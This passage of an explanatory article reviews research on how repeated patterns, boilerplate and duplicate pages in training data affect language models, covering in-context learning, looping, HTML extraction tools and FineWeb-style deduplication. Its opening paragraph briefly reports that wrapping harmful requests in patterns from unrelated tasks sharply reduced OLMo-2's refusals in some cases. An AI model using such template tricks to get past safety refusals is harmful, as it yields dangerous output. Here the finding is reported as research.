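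The researchers also tested existing models on FlanV2, an instruction dataset made by inserting examples into a fixed set of forms. In judging the sentiment of short messages reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o was 69% accurate on forms classed as familiar and 36% accurate on the rest. But a form counted as familiar only if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some drop was almost inevitable. OLMo-2, which is known to have trained on this data, scored 85% on familiar forms and 48% on the rest. Adding patterns from unrelated tasks to harmful requests also changed how often OLMo-2 refused them, in some cases reducing refusals sharply.

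According to Zewe, one remedy the researchers may study is a wider variety of sentence patterns in training data.

### Parallel phrases within a text

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model will continue with "Cairo", even without an instruction to name capitals. In-context learning is this ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Ordinary web text seldom contains neat lists of questions and answers, so it is not obvious how models acquire the ability.

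In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest that models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt comes from pairs of phrases with a similar form in the same stretch of training text. One of their examples contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the first phrase to predict that the second will end in a year.

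To find such pairs, they trained GPT-2 for a single step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it then predicted the last token of the later one better:

```
strength = ln(probability after the step) − ln(probability before it)
```

For example, if the probability of "2013" rose from 0.020 to 0.025, the strength would be 0.22. Phrases that follow the same pattern should score highly, because learning one helps with the other. To save time, the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at once, so they could tell that something in the preceding text helped, but not exactly which phrase.

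The researchers then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the highest-scoring pairs with a random token, and continued training four sizes of GPT-2 on the altered web text. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens chosen at random. They tested the models on nine tasks to be learned from examples in the prompt, such as changing the tense of a verb or recognizing antonyms. Disrupting the parallel phrases reduced in-context learning by 51.1% on average, compared with 1.5% for the random replacements.

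The models could still do the tasks. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, accuracy was about the same whichever tokens they had replaced. The replacements therefore mainly damaged the models' ability to infer a task from a prompt.

Exact repetition explains only part of the effect. When the researchers left pairs that ended in the same two tokens intact, in-context learning still fell by 37.9%. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so many of the patterns spanned several paragraphs.

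The published averages imply that the loss was about 70% for the smallest model but under 40% for the two largest, which had at most 1.6 billion parameters, so even larger models might lose less. Besides removing a pattern, random tokens train a model to expect that patterns will break off. The experiment shows that this training can undo in-context learning, but not that a model would fail to develop it from text without parallel phrases.

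### Exact repeats and copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used a gentler method on models trained from scratch. It left the text unchanged but ignored the loss on any token that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what came next. These tokens made up 31.7% of the data, a sample of the Pile.

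The resulting billion-parameter model was 66% less accurate than a normal one at repeating random sequences. But on 34 tasks like the one about capitals, it scored 19.5%, close to the normal model's 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. These results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' view that in-context learning doesn't depend only on exact repeats.

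Learning to copy seems to depend on phrases that repeat within the training texts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on Common Crawl text cut into short windows. Induction heads, the parts of a network that copy from earlier in the text, did not form when only 30% of the windows contained a repeated word pair. Hernandez and colleagues had found that repeating the same documents many times damages these heads. Repetition can therefore help copying when a phrase recurs within a text, but harm it when the whole text recurs in the dataset.

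### Repeated phrases and loops

Repetition within a text also has a cost. Language models, like Whisper, sometimes get stuck repeating the same words, especially with greedy decoding. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace much of this to repeated phrases in training data. They measured repetition by counting pairs of neighbouring words:

```
repetition rate = 1 − (number of different pairs / total number of pairs)
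```

"The lid on the lid sticks" has five pairs, of which four are different, so its rate is 20%.

The researchers split each of five datasets, including Wikipedia articles and court opinions, into six parts by repetition rate and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and their output repeated itself more than ten times as much as the training data did.

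Repetitive passages may differ from others in ways besides repetition, so a second experiment is more convincing. During training, Li and colleagues randomly hid many of the repeated word pairs from the model's attention, which made it harder to predict a phrase by looking back at its earlier occurrence. The table shows the results for Wikipedia articles.

| Training method | Repetition rate of output | Perplexity |
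|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random words hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated pairs hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |

Text written by people had a rate of 3.56%. Hiding repeated pairs removed most of the looping but raised perplexity, which suggests that these repeats normally help models predict text. People repeat the name of the thing they are writing about, and a model that cannot use the earlier mention predicts the later one less well.

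Looping also has causes other than training data. It became less common as developers trained chatbots on better data, then returned in models that reason at length before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested a small model trained on the output of a larger one. On competition mathematics problems, the small model looped in 30% of its responses and the larger one in 4%.

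Pipis and colleagues argue that models loop because restating a fact is easier to learn than taking the right next step. Suppose the larger model restates something 20% of the time and takes the right step 80% of the time. If the small model cannot tell which of ten possible steps is right, it gives each one 8%. Restating, at 20%, is now the most probable choice, so a model that always takes the most probable choice will keep restating. They add that reasoning data contains a lot of restating and backtracking, which makes loops more likely.

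*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) likewise finds that several mechanisms inside a model can produce the same repetitive output. None of these studies tested speech models, so they may not explain Whisper's loops.

Removing duplicate documents probably does little to prevent looping, since it leaves the repetition inside each document. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) offers weak support for this. Given only the last two tokens at each step, a Pythia model ended up repeating a single token from 46% of random starting points, and a version trained on deduplicated data did so from 43%. GPT-Neo models trained on the same original data did so from at most 5%, so something other than the data also matters.

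### Which repetition the studies tested

| Study | Where the form or phrase recurs | Does the test cover boilerplate? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaib and colleagues (2024) | Across documents | Probably in the memorization test, which used the most common strings in Dolma |
| Shaib and colleagues (2025) | Across fine-tuning examples | No, although FlanV2's fixed forms are similar |
| Chen and colleagues | Within 1,024 tokens of web text | Not separately |
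| Li and colleagues | Within passages of up to 256 tokens | Not separately |

A templated page can repeat text from other pages on the same site and also repeat a pattern within itself. On a page listing twenty of Pike & Daughter's kettles, each entry might have a name, a price and a line about availability. The labels recur on every page of the shop, and the entries on this page all follow the same pattern, much like examples in a prompt. Such a list might therefore help a model learn from examples, even though its labels are boilerplate. It might also make the model more likely to get stuck repeating itself. Testing this would require training one model with such lists and another without them.

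## Separating boilerplate from content in HTML

Text extraction, which turns a page's HTML into plain text, is the first step that determines whether a model trains on a shop's menus, prices and footers. Rule-based tools use signals such as tags, length and links to identify likely content. Researchers have also trained small language models for this step and tested both kinds of tool on real web pages. The tools keep very different text, but the models trained on their output often perform about equally.

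### How the rules work

Builders of open training sets mostly use jusText, trafilatura or resiliparse, which are all rule-based extractors. jusText is the simplest to work through by hand. It comes from Pomikálek's doctoral thesis, *Removing Boilerplate and Duplicate Content from Web Corpora* (2011). According to Masaryk University's *JusText*, the tool removes most text that does not form grammatical sentences, including navigation, advertisements, tables and short notes.

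The program splits a page into blocks at tags such as those for paragraphs and table cells. As docs.rs' *justext 0.2.0* describes, it first classifies each block by itself and then revises doubtful cases by looking at their neighbours. The first stage relies on stopwords, which are very common words such as "the", "to" and "you". Sentences are full of them, and menus have few. With the default thresholds listed in NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, the main rules, applied in order, are:

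```
over 20% of characters in links, or a © sign    → bad
under 70 characters                             → short (bad if it has a link)
at least 32% stopwords and over 200 characters  → good
at least 30% stopwords                          → near-good
anything else                                   → bad
```

In the second stage, a near-good block becomes good unless the nearest blocks already classified as good or bad are bad on both sides. The top and bottom of the page count as bad. A short block becomes good between two good blocks and bad between two bad ones. If it has one of each, it becomes good only if the closest longer block on the bad side is near-good.

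Suppose that Pike & Daughter's kettle page has its product details in a table, that only the menu contains links, and that the shop adds this licence to the footer:

```
You may copy the photographs and text on this site for your own use or for
teaching, as long as you name the shop and link to the page they came from.
For any other use, please write to us first and wait for our reply.
```

The table shows what jusText would do with the page before and after this change.

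| Block | Characters | First stage | Without the licence | With the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | mostly links | bad | removed | removed |
| Cookie notice | 101 | near-good | removed | kept |
| Each cell of the product table | under 70 | short | removed | kept |
| Advice about the lid | 98 | near-good | removed | kept |
| Licence | 218 | good | – | kept |
| Copyright line | has a © sign | bad | removed | removed |

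jusText wrongly labels the licence as content, or "good", because it is long and full of stopwords. It then keeps the cookie notice, the product table and the advice because a good block follows them. Without the licence, no block would be good, and jusText would remove everything, including the only two sentences written about this kettle.

The other two tools depend more on the page's code. Trafilatura combines rules about page structure with fallbacks to other extractors such as jusText. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a compromise between missing content and keeping boilerplate. Trafilatura tries to keep lists, tables and comments as well as full sentences, so it would probably keep the kettle's product table.

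Resiliparse is fast because it uses simple rules about tags and labels. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* includes an example page with a menu and a copyright line. The basic mode keeps both, while the main-content mode removes them because the page's code marks them as navigation and footer. The main-content mode would also remove Pike & Daughter's licence if the shop's software labels the footer. A licence or cookie notice in an ordinary, unlabelled paragraph would probably stay.

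Resiliparse can also garble tables. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft table in which Resiliparse ran the columns together, turning the year 2002 and two counts of 225 into "2002225225". On a news page, it returned a list of trending headlines instead of the article.

### Early comparisons

*DataComp-LM* (2024) tested whether these differences affect the models trained on the text. It extracted text from the same web pages in three ways, applied the same filters to each version, and trained a model with about a billion parameters on each. In the table, a score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 100 means it answered everything correctly.

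| Source of text | Core score (22 tasks) | Extended score (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| Trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Common Crawl's own plain text | 20.7 | 12.2 |

C4 and Dolma both used the text that Common Crawl extracts from HTML, which keeps most of the boilerplate. Models trained on text from trafilatura or another extractor did clearly better on the core tasks than models trained on Common Crawl's text, though trafilatura's advantage nearly disappeared on the larger set of tasks. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) also reports that Common Crawl's text contained too much boilerplate and that a model trained on trafilatura's output did better.

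*DataComp-LM* treated resiliparse and trafilatura as equally good extractors and chose resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast. Repeated training runs support the judgment that they are equally good. Li and colleagues trained three small models on each extractor's output, and the average scores were 28.3 for resiliparse and 28.6 for trafilatura, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0.

*FLUX* (2026) found a larger difference. From the same 10,000 archive files, resiliparse produced 279 billion tokens and trafilatura 137 billion, but the model trained on trafilatura's text scored higher (0.433 compared with 0.409). If both models trained on the same number of tokens, as the matched set-up suggests, the comparison does not penalize trafilatura for producing about half as much text. Having less text would matter to a developer who is running out of data.

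### Pages that only one extractor keeps

Extractors with similar scores can produce very different datasets. Li and colleagues applied all three extractors to the same pages, then ran the rest of *DataComp-LM*'s pipeline on each version. The pipeline's last filter keeps roughly the 11% of pages that a quality classifier rates highest. Only 39% of the pages that survived in at least one version survived in more than one.

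The classifier scores the extracted text, so a leftover menu or a missing table can change whether a page passes the threshold. Some of the difference comes from deduplication, because separate runs may keep different copies of the same page. But when the researchers combined the three versions and deduplicated them again, the token count fell by only 7 to 8%, so most of the extra pages were not near-duplicates.

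Combining the versions produced up to 71% more tokens than resiliparse alone, or 58% after the second deduplication. The 71% also depends on a looser quality threshold for two of the extractors. The table separates the effect of combining versions from the effect of the looser threshold for models with 7 billion parameters. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Training data | Tokens | Core score | MMLU |
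|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse, top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse, top 15% | 540 billion | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Resiliparse, top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three, top 11% of each | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three, top 11% of resiliparse and top 15% of the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

At the same threshold, combining the extractors added about 46%. Lowering the threshold for resiliparse alone to the top 15% added almost as much, with similar scores. The combination has a clear advantage only at about 650 billion tokens, and only on MMLU. Each row is a single training run, so even that result is uncertain.

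Extra text helped more when data was scarce. In a small experiment, a billion-parameter model trained for 15 passes over resiliparse's text scored 30.8, while one trained for 8.7 passes over the combined text scored 33.5. When there was enough text for about two to four passes, the scores did not differ, which fits the earlier findings on repeating whole datasets. The experiment did not include a looser resiliparse threshold, which would also have reduced the repetition.

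### Tables and code

The choice of extractor matters more for text that isn't written in sentences. Li and colleagues collected pages with data tables, extracted them with each tool, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 20% these pages and 80% ordinary web text. They then asked the models questions about Wikipedia tables.

The model trained on resiliparse's version scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura's and 1.6 for jusText's. A model trained without the extra pages scored 1.1. JusText usually removes tables. Trafilatura tries to convert them to Markdown, a simple format for structured text, but sometimes loses the contents. In one table of a Pokémon's moves, it kept the column headings and almost none of the data.

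These results provide little evidence about product tables, because the researchers trained a classifier to discard tables of little use and took many of its negative examples from web addresses containing words such as "shop", "cart" and "products". The results also don't show whether a model gains anything from a million tables like the kettle's.

They ran a similar test on pages with program code, measuring the share of programming problems that models solved at the first attempt. When they used these pages in the last stage of training, the model scored 25.0% with resiliparse, 24.0% with trafilatura and 21.4% with jusText, which often removes the code and leaves only the surrounding explanation. Using general web text instead gave 22.5%, a better score than with jusText. But when they trained models from scratch, none of the three versions improved the score.

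### Labelling blocks with a small model

In November 2025, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and their colleagues described a method that replaces the rules with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains the model in the most detail. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a web dataset of 7.3 trillion tokens built with the system, which it calls MinerU-HTML.

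A program first simplifies the page by deleting scripts, styling, elements marked as headers or sidebars, and most of the remaining code except labels that suggest a block's purpose. It then splits the page wherever a browser would start a new line, but normally keeps each table or list whole. In Ma and colleagues' version, it also shortens long paragraphs to their first 200 characters, because the model only needs to recognize a block. These steps cut the average page from about 44,700 tokens to 5,700.

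The model then labels each numbered block as "main" or "other". For the kettle page, a sensible answer might be

```
1 other   (menu)
2 other   (cookie notice)
3 main    (product table)
4 main    (advice about the lid)
5 other   (Add to basket)
6 other   (Customers also bought)
7 other   (copyright line)
```

The software lets the model output only those two labels for each block, so the model cannot invent text. Finally, the program takes blocks 3 and 4 from a fuller copy of the page and converts them to Markdown.

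Liu and colleagues used a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label 986,442 pages for training. They then tested the smaller model on 7,809 pages where people had marked the main content. The table shows F1 scores based on the five-word runs shared by the extracted text and the human version. The second column is for a collection of older tests compiled by other researchers.

| Extractor | New test | Older tests |
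|---|---|---|
| Dripper | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| Trafilatura | 0.640 | 0.783 |
| Resiliparse | 0.629 | 0.723 |
| JusText | 0.478 | 0.693 |

GPT-5 scored 0.902 on the new test when it labelled the blocks instead, so the small model does nearly as well as a far larger one. But the small model's lead over trafilatura shrinks from 24 points on the new test to 3 on the older ones. The new test has harder layouts, and its score includes structure, which the older plain-text tests don't measure. It also uses the developers' own definition of main content, which may favour their model.

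Scores for structure also don't reliably predict usefulness in training. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the system scored 0.74 for preserving tables, trafilatura 0.34 and resiliparse 0.02. Yet resiliparse's tables were the most useful in Li and colleagues' experiments. Resiliparse separates cells with spaces, which lowers its score on a test of table markup, but a model can apparently still learn from the tables.

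Ma and colleagues extracted text from two Common Crawl snapshots with both their system and trafilatura, filtered both versions in the same way, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens of each. The model trained on their system's text averaged 50.82% on 13 tasks, compared with 49.74% for the model trained on trafilatura's. *Dripper* reports identical figures, so the two papers seem to describe the same experiment.

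The new system's model was ahead at 14 of the 15 points where the researchers tested it during training. The size of the lead is less certain. Its score fell from 50.43% to 49.61% between two consecutive tests, which put it slightly behind, and then rose to 50.64%. Differences of a percentage point may therefore be partly due to chance.

### Extracting and cleaning in one model

Extraction leaves some pages that are spam or badly written, and others with a few stray lines in the main text. Pipelines usually handle these with further rules that keep or drop whole pages. Yu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University trained one 0.6-billion-parameter model, ReScraper, to do both jobs.

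ReScraper receives all the visible text of a page as numbered lines and first lists the lines that are not main content. It then keeps the rest, edits out further lines or phrases, deletes the page, or rewrites it. On the original ten-line kettle page, it could remove the menu and cookie notice with "rm 1-2" and everything after the advice with "rm 8-10".

Three other models supplied ReScraper's training examples. Dripper marked the boilerplate, Qwen3.8-27B decided whether to keep, edit or delete each page, and a third model rewrote deleted pages that had some educational value. The first round of training used 1.38 million examples, few of them rewrites, and the second used 131,000, 30% of them rewrites. In one test, ReScraper turned a second-hand book listing, a typical templated page, into readable text that kept every field.

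The researchers used ReScraper on 18 million pages and trained models of three sizes on the result. Compared with Dripper followed by a standard set of filtering rules, ReScraper raised the core score by about 0.008 (a relative 5.8%) for a 400-million-parameter model and 0.021 (8.3%) for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores from repeated runs of the smaller model on ReScraper's data had a standard deviation of 0.004, so its gain could be due to chance. The larger model's gain is more convincing, though it comes from single runs.

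Most of ReScraper's advantage over Dripper seems to come from cleaning. When the researchers replaced ReScraper's extraction with Dripper's and kept the other steps, the larger model lost only 3.6%. They also combined the same filtering rules with resiliparse, trafilatura, jusText and Dripper, and at 1.4 billion parameters the four results were within 0.003 of one another. Dripper had much better extraction scores but no visible advantage in this test, which weakens the case that better extraction alone improves a model.

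Leaving boilerplate in the text made a large difference. The researchers switched off one ReScraper step at a time and trained a new 1.4-billion-parameter model on each resulting version of the text.

| Step switched off | Tokens before repetition | Core score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 billion | 0.273 | – |
| Extraction | 14.1 billion | 0.228 | −16.6% |
| Deleting pages | 9.1 billion | 0.250 | −8.8% |
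| Rewriting | 6.6 billion | 0.252 | −7.8% |
| Editing | 7.8 billion | 0.267 | −2.4% |

Without extraction, almost half the tokens were boilerplate. All the models trained on 28.8 billion tokens, so the model trained without extraction went through the content about twice, and the normal model nearly four times. Some of the drop in performance must come from this difference, and the experiment cannot show whether the boilerplate also did harm. Still, it comes closer than the experiments with repeated documents to measuring how much menus and footers harm a model.

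ReScraper keeps less text than other cleaning models, so a long training run has to repeat it more. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on ReScraper's text went through each token about 7.5 times, compared with 4.1 to 5.2 times for text from three rival systems, and still scored 3.8 to 7.2% higher. For this model, the better text apparently more than made up for the extra repetition. The comparison did not include Dripper.

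### Costs and losses

Running even a small model on every page takes a lot of computing time. Yu and colleagues report that processing their 18 million pages on an H200 graphics processor took 494 hours with ReScraper and 1,366 hours with Dripper, while training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took 240 hours. At the same rates, the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot would take about 59,000 hours with ReScraper and 162,000 with Dripper. By comparison, *FLUX* reports that resiliparse took 6.6 hours and trafilatura 47 hours to process 10,000 archive files, roughly a tenth of a snapshot, on one ordinary server without graphics processors.

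The compute needed for extraction is easier to justify for large models. ReScraper used about five times as much compute per token of finished text as training the 2.8-billion-parameter model on that token once. Training compute grows with model size, so the two would be about equal for a 14-billion-parameter model. Extraction would be a small part of the total for much larger models, or for data that many models share.

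Ma and colleagues reduce the computation needed by grouping pages with the same structure within a site, running the model on one page from each group and turning its labels into rules for the others. They estimate that 300 billion archived pages form about 1.2 billion groups, so the model has to process only 0.4% of pages. At that rate, Dripper would need about 650 hours for the August snapshot. However, a mistake on the sample page would affect every page in its group. If the sample kettle had no advice about its lid, the rules might discard such advice from every other product page.

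Stricter extraction can also remove useful text. A language model rated the output of Ma and colleagues' system better than trafilatura's in 72% of cases. But when their system extracted less text than trafilatura, the model usually rated trafilatura's output better, often because their system had missed part of the main content.

Extraction is especially likely to remove licences and credits. The new test's annotators had instructions to exclude copyright footers, and resiliparse's main-content mode also removes footers. Deduplication would normally leave one copy of Pike & Daughter's licence in the data, but an extractor that recognizes footers removes it from every page.

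## FineWeb and the limits of removing duplicate pages

After extraction, most pipelines compare whole pages and delete the near-duplicates. Lee and colleagues found that this made models trained on C4 reproduce less memorized text without making them worse at predicting text. But when Hugging Face built FineWeb, an English web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, its researchers found that deleting nearly all the copies hardly helped, and that keeping many of them produced better models. For several later datasets, developers kept one copy of each page and then chose how often to repeat it.

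The experiments deal with duplicates of whole pages. Many of the copies are ordinary pages that Common Crawl captured more than once, and the boilerplate is mainly in templated pages such as standard terms and conditions.

### Deduplicating 96 snapshots

FineWeb's researchers started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which contained 36 trillion tokens after text extraction and basic filtering. They searched for near-duplicates using MinHash on five-word runs, with 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, two pages that share 80% of their runs have a 92% chance of matching, and two that share 70% have a 56% chance. With the settings Lee and colleagues used on C4, pages that share 70% have a 30% chance. FineWeb's pipeline also treats every match as a duplicate without comparing the two pages directly, so it merges templated pages more readily.

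The researchers first removed near-duplicates across the whole dataset, working backwards from the newest snapshot and comparing each one with all the newer ones. They then tried deduplicating each snapshot separately.

To compare the results, they trained two models on each version of the data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on a random sample of 350 billion tokens. They used RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, for comparison.

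| Deduplication | Tokens left | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 trillion | Starting point |
| Across all snapshots | 4 trillion | Slightly better, but far below RefinedWeb |
| Within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Equal to RefinedWeb |

Removing another 16 trillion tokens of copies from FineWeb made the models trained on it worse. Heavy deduplication does not always produce a poor dataset, however, since *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes its deduplication as aggressive.

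### The leftovers of one old snapshot

To find out why, the researchers looked at a snapshot from late 2013. The global method had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed pages among themselves, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on these and another on the kept pages. The model trained on the removed pages did better. The researchers also read samples and found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text among the kept pages.

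The global method kept a copy of each good page in a newer snapshot, but it changed those pages' weight in the dataset. Suppose a guide to descaling kettles stays online for years and appears in 50 snapshots, while a page of random keywords disappears after a week and appears in one. A third page, of standard terms and conditions, appears on 10,000 shops' sites in each of the 50 snapshots. The table shows how many copies each method would keep.

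| Page | No deduplication | Across all snapshots | Within each snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to descaling | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Random keywords | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Terms and conditions | 500,000 | 1 | 50 |

Global deduplication leaves one copy each of the keyword page and the guide, so they count equally. Each old snapshot also adds its own short-lived pages, so these accumulate while each lasting page is reduced to a single copy. Deduplicating each snapshot separately keeps more copies of the guide than of the keyword page and still removes 99.99% of the copies of the terms and conditions.

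Other datasets that keep the newest copy of a duplicated page also lose most of their old pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that less than 20% of its pages captured around 2020 remained after deduplication. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), which describes a mathematical dataset, followed FineWeb in deduplicating within snapshots, then also compared neighbouring snapshots.

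FineWeb used the text left after global deduplication as examples of bad text. It compared the two versions of the 2013 snapshot on more than 50 statistics and looked for values that were more common in the globally deduplicated one. The three resulting filters remove pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one percentage point. Menus and lists of links have all three features, and a page can consist mostly of such boilerplate even if it has no near-duplicates.

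### Lighter global methods

The researchers also tried four gentler ways of removing copies across snapshots, each applied to the 20 trillion tokens left by the separate method.

| What the method removed | Share of tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| All but one page per web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| All but one copy of every line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| The same, but only lines of at least 10 words, then pages with fewer than three sentences | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
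| All but one copy of every three-line span, treating all numbers as the same | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

All four methods made the models worse. The result of deduplicating by web address is the most informative, because that method removes little except later captures of the same page. If those captures were only wasted text, removing them should have helped or made no difference.

These tests provide much less evidence about the harm repetition does in a long training run. A sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of the full 20 trillion, so even a page with a copy in all 96 snapshots would appear fewer than twice on average. Training on the whole dataset could include that page 96 times. FineWeb's researchers made a similar point by simulating 100 identical snapshots, where a sample of a billion tokens contained almost no repeats. Their experiments therefore mainly compare different mixtures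 of pages. They also measured only benchmark scores, not memorization, which dozens of copies of a page probably make more likely.

### Very large clusters

FineWeb's researchers suggested that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of near-duplicates, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 (roughly the number of snapshots) can do harm. They did not train models on the two kinds of cluster separately, so this remained a hypothesis.

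Descriptions of large clusters support the first half of this claim. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* lists licences in which only the names differ and placeholder text written for search engines as examples of the templated documents that MinHash finds. Zyphra, an AI company that compared several open datasets, found that large clusters usually contained repeated advertisements, licence templates and other low-quality text. One cluster of nearly a million pages, apparently from advertisements, remained in the dataset built for *DataComp-LM*, which had been deduplicated in ten separate parts.

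### Weights from filtering rates

If pages without near-duplicates are often junk and the largest clusters of near-duplicates are often boilerplate, the best pages should be in mid-sized clusters. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *FineWeb2*, a dataset covering more than a thousand languages other than English. They removed near-duplicates across all snapshots, separately for each language, but recorded how many pages each cluster contained. They could then repeat the copy they kept from each cluster as many times as they liked, a step they call rehydration.

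To choose the number of repeats, Penedo and colleagues checked how often their quality filters rejected pages from clusters of each size. In French, the rejection rate was above average for pages with no copies and for the most heavily copied pages, and lower in between. Most of the other languages they checked showed the same U-shaped pattern, though its position depended on the size of the collection. They also report that models trained on different ranges of cluster size gave closely matching results, which is more direct evidence than the rejection rates alone.

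The cluster size with the lowest rejection rate got a weight of 10, so pages from such clusters appear ten times. Every size with a rejection rate above the overall average got a weight of 1. For sizes in between, linear interpolation would give

```
weight = 1 + 9 × (overall rate − rate for this size) / (overall rate − lowest rate)
```

For example, if the filters rejected 50% of pages overall, 30% of those at the best cluster size and 40% of those at another size, pages at that other size would appear 5.5 times on average.

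After each step, the researchers trained a model with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. The table gives the average scores for six languages, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Language | Before deduplication | After global deduplication | After filtering | After rehydration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
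| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

Global deduplication raised the score by about 0.5 points on average but slightly lowered it for French and Thai. Rehydration added 1.0 to 1.8 points in every language. A gain this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, even if each score comes from a single model. The weights depend on the quality filters, though, so rehydration acts partly as a second round of filtering. A comparison with weights based on the original number of copies would show how much the U-shaped pattern matters.

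In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule for a dataset of European Portuguese from the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. A page's weight rises with the size of its cluster, but they cap the weight for very large clusters, which they take to be spam or boilerplate. If the cap is only an upper limit, it is milder than the rule in FineWeb2, which would reduce such pages to a single copy. The weights are optional labels in the dataset, and the researchers did not compare models trained with and without the cap.

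Cluster size in their archive also depends on how often the crawler captures a site. Arquivo.pt captures some news sites every day and stores the results in quarterly collections, while it captures the general Portuguese web only once a quarter. A page on one of those news sites could therefore have about 90 copies in one collection just because it stayed online for three months. Deduplication within collections cut the number of pages by about 80%, from 731 million to 148 million.

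### Down-weighting common text

He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, delete nothing and do not count copies. They train a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it, and use it to calculate how common a page's wording is. If the simple model gives the page's *N* tokens the probabilities *P*1 to *PN*, then

```
commonness = (P1 × P2 × ... × PN)^(1/N)
weight     = C × (1 / commonness)^T
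```

where *T* sets how strongly commonness affects the weight, and *C* makes the weights add up to one. Commonness is 1 divided by perplexity under the simple model. That model learns from the same dataset, so text with many copies becomes easy for it to predict and gets a low weight. In practice, the researchers sorted the pages into 20 groups by commonness and gave all the pages in a group the same weight. The least common group had about ten times the weight of the most common one.

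They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens from three web datasets and tested them on 12 tasks. The averages for the last two datasets are calculated from the published scores for each task.

| Dataset | Normal sampling | SoftDedup |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama (light deduplication) | 36.8% | 38.6% |
| SlimPajama (RedPajama after MinHash) | 37.4% | 38.4% |
| RefinedWeb (heavy deduplication) | 39.0% | 40.0% |

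On RedPajama, down-weighting with SoftDedup helped more than removing near-duplicates with MinHash. Running MinHash before SoftDedup gave about the same score as SoftDedup alone. Each result comes from one training run, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

The gains on the two deduplicated datasets suggest that SoftDedup does more than correct for copies. A plain sentence made of everyday phrases has high commonness even if it occurs only once. A list of random keywords has low commonness and would get a high weight, and FineWeb's researchers found pages like that in what remained of the 2013 snapshot after deduplication. SoftDedup probably avoided the problem because the makers of all three datasets had already filtered out much of the junk, so it may work less well on rawer text.

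### Living documents and legal templates

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers also removed near-duplicates globally and then chose how often to repeat each page. Their web data came from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. Removing exact duplicates reduced it from 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion, and they then used MinHash to remove near-duplicates across all the snapshots and their other sources.

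The developers examined the resulting clusters. The smallest typically contained pages that differed only in formatting or a few words. Small clusters often came from what the developers call a living document, such as a staff list updated over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more pages usually contained generic templates, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions that companies use on many sites.

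Even so, they gave the largest clusters the highest weight. The table shows the weights and how much of the training data each group of web pages supplied. Its last column gives the share of each group's text that came from a subset selected for quality using a small language model and a formatting score. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the published proportions.

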